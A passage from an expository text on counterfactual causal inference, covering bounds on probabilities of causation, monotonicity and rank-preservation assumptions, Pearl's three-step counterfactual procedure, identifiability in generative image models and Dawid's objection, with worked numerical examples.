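Unlike bounds, such an interval depends on the prior. The data can't favour one value over another within the tight bounds, so with enough data, the prior alone determines how the answers are distributed there. If the answers for the participant who failed without counselling were spread evenly between 0.46 and 1, the interval would run from about 0.475 to 0.987. A prior that concentrated them around 0.7 would give a much narrower interval without any further evidence, and the true value could then easily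 lie outside it.

Raghavan and Bareinboim tried this method on the speeding tickets, with three car colours and hidden factors that could affect both the colour and the ticket. They generated five random models and drew 10,000 samples from each distribution an experimenter could observe. They then estimated how likely a driver who did not get a ticket would have been to get one in a car of another colour. In all five models, the 95% interval was narrower with data from counterfactual randomization than with records and ordinary trials. This gain can be real with three colours. The comparison of sampled intervals also doesn't rely on the lemma whose bounds are too wide, although one model's chart also shows those bounds. The interval for the natural direct effect, which the extra data identify, shrank to the true value.

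### Bounds on each input's share

When there are several inputs, a range for one natural total effect gives a range for the counterfactual Shapley values. In the example of the trader and the coin, the effect of X₁ alone can be anything from 0 to 1/2, so its Shapley value lies between 0 and 1/4. The two Shapley values sum to the joint effect of 1/2, so the value for X₂ lies between 1/4 and 1/2.

With more inputs, several effects are unknown at once. An analyst can bound each effect separately and combine the extremes, but the resulting bounds may be too wide, because a single model may not produce all the extremes together. To get tight bounds, the analyst has to minimize and maximize the share itself.

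Lee and colleagues show ranges of this kind in their experiment with coloured digits. In their chart, the error bars on SHAP and do-Shapley values show estimation error, which more images would reduce. The error bars on counterfactual Shapley values instead show bounds from interventional data, so more images of the same kind could not settle whether the hue of the white zeros has a value of exactly 0.

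## Assumptions under which the effect takes a single value

The bounds stay wide because nothing in the data links a person's two potential outcomes. An analyst can assume a link, which often narrows the bounds to a single value. How much to trust that value depends partly on whether any data could have shown the assumption to be false.

### An input that never works against the outcome

For a yes-or-no input and outcome, monotonicity is the assumption that the input never prevents the outcome, so no unit has Y_0 = 1 and Y_1 = 0. In the loan example, this means that no applicant would get the loan without a guarantor but be refused with one.

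The program approved 55 of the 100 applicants, and it would approve 40 if nobody had a guarantor. Under monotonicity, all of those 40 are among the 55. The other 15 got loans that they would not have got without a guarantor, so each of them must have had one. In symbols,

P(Y = 1) − P(Y_0 = 1) = P(Y_0 = 0, X = 1, Y = 1).

Write x for having a guarantor, x' for not having one and y for approval. Dividing by P(x, y) gives the probability of necessity, in a formula that goes back to Tian and Pearl:

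PN = (P(y) − P(y_{x'})) / P(x, y) = (0.55 − 0.40) / 0.45 = 1/3.

The natural total effect is half of this, 1/6, as in the full table.

One third is also the lower end of the range from 15/45 to 20/45 that records and a trial allow. Any higher value requires that some of the 5 refused applicants with guarantors would have got a loan without a guarantor. Monotonicity rules this out, so it attributes as little to the input as the data allow. The assumption therefore benefits the defendant, and a plaintiff who wins under it would also win without it.

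The trial is still needed under monotonicity, because the formula includes P(y_{x'}). Models A and B are both monotone and fitted the same loan records, but their probabilities of necessity were 1 and 0. Hashimoto, Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Bounds and Identification of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes and Observed Variables*, found the same limit with Portuguese school records on study time and marks. Under every form of monotonicity they tried, the range was 0 to 100% unless they also assumed no confounding.

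With three or more input values, even a trial may not be enough, but counterfactual randomization can provide the missing information. In the earlier example with two kinds of session, that experiment left the missing probability for individual sessions between 0.6 and 1. If individual sessions never do harm, everyone who succeeded without counselling would also have succeeded with them, and the probability is exactly 0.6.

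Dawid and colleagues warn that monotonicity is hard to justify without additional knowledge, because it concerns pairs of outcomes that nobody observes together. They describe one kind of knowledge that would justify it. Suppose Ann's medicine always produces antibodies, which some children have without it, and no child gets well without antibodies. Then the medicine can't take antibodies away, and antibodies can't keep a child ill, so the medicine never does harm.

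### What data can show about monotonicity

The counselling data rule out monotonicity in both directions. The success rate is 0.18 in the records, while in the trial it is 0.605 without counselling and 0.225 with it. If counselling never prevented success, the rate in the records would be at least 0.605. If counselling never brought about success, the rate in the records would be at least 0.225. Among 2,000 participants, counselling must have prevented success for at least 850 of the people the officer sent, and would have brought it about for at least 90 of those the officer did not send.

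The trial alone would not have revealed this, because a drop from 60.5% to 22.5% is what we would expect from a treatment that harms many people and helps nobody.

A weaker assumption is still possible, that counselling never harms the people the officer doesn't send. The missing probability for those who failed is then (0.65 − 0.35)/0.65 = 0.46, and the natural total effect is −0.39, the end of its range nearest zero. But anyone who assumes this has to explain why counselling does so much harm in one group and none in the other.

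Data can also confirm monotonicity. Mueller and Pearl's *Monotonicity* identifies when observational and experimental data show that it holds, when they show that it is violated, and when they do neither. In the lawsuit over Mr. A's death, the data imply that nobody who chose the drug would have died without it, so the drug cannot have saved anyone in that group. For the loans, monotonicity holds, but the analyst's data neither confirm it nor rule it out.

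An analyst who finds "never" too strong can instead cap the share of people harmed, an approach Hashimoto and colleagues credit to Mueller and Pearl. If having a guarantor causes at most 2 applicants in 100 to be refused a loan, the probability of necessity lies between 15/45 and 17/45.

Hashimoto and colleagues extend such assumptions to inputs and outcomes with several ordered values, and compute the bounds with a linear program. If no model fits both the data and the assumption, the program has no solution, and they advise researchers to withdraw or revise the assumption. One of their applications is a trial from the late 1980s that assigned pupils in 79 Tennessee schools to regular classes, regular classes with a teacher's aide, or small classes. They asked how many pupils would score in the bottom quarter in either kind of regular class but above it in a small one:

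| Assumption | Share of pupils |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 26.1% |
| An aide never lowers a pupil's score | 6.4% to 26.1% |
| A small class is never worse than a regular one with an aide | 0 to 6.4% |
| Both of these, with up to 5% exceptions to each | 1.4% to 11.4% |
| Neither change ever lowers the score, and no change raises it by more than one quarter | 6.4% |

The ranges in the second and third rows overlap only at 6.4%, so those two assumptions together determine the answer. The limit of one quarter in the last row doesn't narrow the answer to this question further, though it does for others. The evidence that an aide never lowers a score is weak. Pupils with an aide scored 0.4 points lower on average than pupils without one, a difference well within sampling error.

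The estimate of a single value can still be imprecise. Under the strongest assumptions, an estimated 57.5% of top-scoring girls in the Portuguese data needed their ten-plus weekly hours of study, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 74%.

Monotonicity also helps in larger diagrams. *Counterfactual Identification Under Monotonicity Constraints* (Maiti, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) uses it to reduce a wider class of counterfactual questions to ones that ordinary experiments can answer.

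### Keeping one's rank

When the outcome is a number, knowing that a treatment never lowers it doesn't settle how much it raises it. Analysts often assume instead that people keep their rank. Under rank preservation, or comonotonicity, a patient whose blood pressure is at the 80th percentile on one dose would also be at the 80th percentile on another. The missing outcome is then

Y_x = Q_x(F_{x'}(y')),

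where F_{x'}(y') is the share of the group with an outcome of at most y' under the actual input x', and Q_x turns that share back into an outcome under x.

Suppose a patient's reading of 160 is at the 80th percentile of their group, and the same group's readings on the other dose would range evenly from 100 to 150. At the same percentile, this patient's reading would have been 140. If half of all patients take each dose, the natural total effect of the dose is 0.5 × (160 − 140) = 10 points. The analyst still has to learn the distribution of the group's readings on the other dose, either from records without confounding or from counterfactual randomization.

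*Assessing the Causes of Continuous Effects by Posterior Effects of Causes* uses this assumption, calling it "perfect positive rank". Under it, the patient with the highest blood pressure among those who exercise and have healthy hearts would also have the highest among those who don't exercise and have unhealthy hearts. Matching percentiles in this way gives each patient's blood pressure under any combination of the causes.

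Ranks are not enough when one cause affects another. To work out what lack of exercise did to a patient with heart disease, a doctor also has to know whether the patient would have had heart disease even with exercise. The paper therefore also assumes monotonicity among the causes, meaning that no risk factor ever prevents a later one. The paper notes that nobody can test this assumption directly, but data can contradict it.

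Gao and Zhao rely on rank preservation in *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance*, and they show what goes wrong without it. In their example, the input is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and two models give these outcomes:

| | Half of the units | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2 if the input is 1, −2 if it is −1 | 0 either way |
| Model 2 | 2 if the input is 1, 0 if it is −1 | 0 if the input is 1, −2 if it is −1 |

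Models 1 and 2 produce the same records and trial results, but only Model 2 preserves ranks. The measure of how much of the variation involves the input is 1 in Model 1 and 1/2 in Model 2. For a case with input 1 and outcome 2, the natural total effect is 2 in Model 1 and 1 in Model 2.

No data could refute rank preservation in this example, because a rank-preserving model can reproduce any outcomes observed in the trials under each input. The model assigns every unit a random percentile, which the unit keeps under every input. With confounding, records and experiments together can sometimes refute the assumption. For a yes-or-no outcome, rank preservation means that the input either never prevents the outcome or never causes it, and the counselling data rule out both possibilities.

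Gao and Zhao apply their method to the incomes of American adults in 1994 and 2018. They assume, in effect, that a woman at the 70th percentile for women of her race and education would be at the 70th percentile for comparable men if she were a man. Education accounts for 5.4% to 15.7% of the variation in log income and sex for 1.3% to 9.3%, depending on year and age group. Two other ways of estimating the percentiles gave considerably different results.

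They concede that the assumption may fail in applications. But for a single variable such as sex, rank preservation gives the lowest share of variation compatible with the data and the diagram, so the figure is conservative. For single cases, rank preservation does not always give the lowest effect. In the example above, a case with input 1 and outcome 0 has an effect of 1 under rank preservation and 0 in Model 1.

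### Computing from a complete model

If an analyst knows every equation, no further assumption is necessary. Pearl's procedure has three steps, called abduction, action and prediction. Take the earlier example of the shop's discount:

customers = discount + u₂

profit = −discount + 2 × customers + u₃

All quantities are measured from their ordinary levels. One day the discount is 1, customers are 3 and profit is 6.

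1. Infer the unobserved factors from what happened. Here u₂ = 3 − 1 = 2 and u₃ = 6 + 1 − 6 = 1.
2. Change the input. Set the discount to 0 and leave u₂ and u₃ alone.
3. Recompute the outcome. There would have been 2 customers and a profit of 4 + 1 = 5.

The discount therefore raised profit by 1. To compute the natural total effect, the analyst repeats the last two steps with discounts drawn from their ordinary distribution and averages the results. Because these equations are linear and the average discount is 0, this effect is also 1.

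If the evidence doesn't determine the unobserved factors exactly, the first step gives probabilities for them, and the analyst averages over those.

The first step also explains why, in the simulations by Bynum and colleagues, networks trained on counterfactual pairs recovered individual effects equally well whether or not the outcomes were noisy. A person's noise is the same in both members of a pair, so it cancels when the network compares them.

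The procedure returns a number even if the equations are wrong. Records and trial results can refute equations that don't reproduce them, but models that fit equally well can give different counterfactual outcomes, as in the example of the trader and the coin.

This problem is easy to miss in generative image models. Suppose a network turns a hidden code and a label, "smiling" or "not smiling", into a photograph of a face. A second version of the network shuffles the codes for the unsmiling faces, so that the code for Anna smiling produces Ben when the label changes. If every face still comes up as often as before, both versions generate the same photographs in the same proportions, so training that only compares generated photographs with real ones cannot distinguish them. Yet if an analyst infers the code from Anna's smiling photograph and switches the label, the second version produces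 a realistic picture of Ben.

A real network may well keep the same person, but the same freedom also applies to subtler details, such as whether her mouth would have been closed without the smile. A good fit to the photographs doesn't determine these details. De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025) criticize recent methods for this in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, writing that their lack of identification undermines the causal validity of their estimates.

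Rank preservation doesn't carry over directly to pictures, because one face doesn't rank above another. Optimal transport is a substitute that pairs the outcomes under two inputs so that the total change is as small as possible. When outcomes are single numbers and change is measured by squared distance, this pairing preserves ranks. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues use optimal transport to give conditions under which counterfactuals for outcomes like pictures are identified. They don't show that a real smile changes a face in the way those conditions require.

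### Dawid's objection

In 2000, the statistician Philip Dawid objected to conclusions that depend on how a unit's potential outcomes are related. Nobody can observe those outcomes together, so no experiment can check such conclusions. Two analysts could agree about the result of every possible trial and still disagree about whether the medicine cured Ann.

The objection doesn't apply to every counterfactual claim, since the counselling data refuted two assumptions about pairs of potential outcomes. Raghavan and Bareinboim cite Dawid for the view that counterfactual distributions are inaccessible, and answer that experimenters can sample some of them directly. But their own theorem implies that no such experiment can measure the term needed to answer a why-question. Dawid's point holds for that term unless an analyst can run the same case twice, as with a deterministic program.

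One reply is that people need answers to these questions anyway. Rubinstein, Cuellar and Malinsky (2024), in *Mediated probabilities of causation*, give the example of a cancer patient who was exposed to a herbicide. The average effect shows whether the herbicide is harmful in general, but not how likely it is that the herbicide, rather than smoking, caused this patient's cancer. A court still has to decide the case, and it can't avoid counterfactual assumptions by using only population figures. If it treats the excess risk among exposed people, as a share of their total risk, as the probability that the exposure caused the illness, it assumes monotonicity and no confounding.

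This reply shows why the claims matter, but not that anyone can know whether they are true. It also doesn't help much that the claims have a definite meaning. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* points out that a counterfactual can be well specified even when no available experiment can measure it. Each structural causal model gives a definite answer, but Dawid's difficulty is how to choose between models that fit the data equally well.

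Bounds are a better reply, because they don't require that choice. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) describes them as a way to make explicit when full identification is impossible and still show what an analyst can learn. Dawid himself later worked on bounds, and in a 2022 paper he and his colleagues argue that narrow bounds can serve as estimates and that even fairly wide ones can show that an outcome was more likely than not due to the input. Very wide bounds are also useful, because they show that a confident claim about the cause reflects prior beliefs and not data.

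Bounds keep the evidence separate from the assumptions. Someone who sees only the figure of −0.39 for the participant who failed without counselling can't tell that the data alone allow any value down to −0.85. Bounds still rely on the untestable idea that both potential outcomes exist at once.
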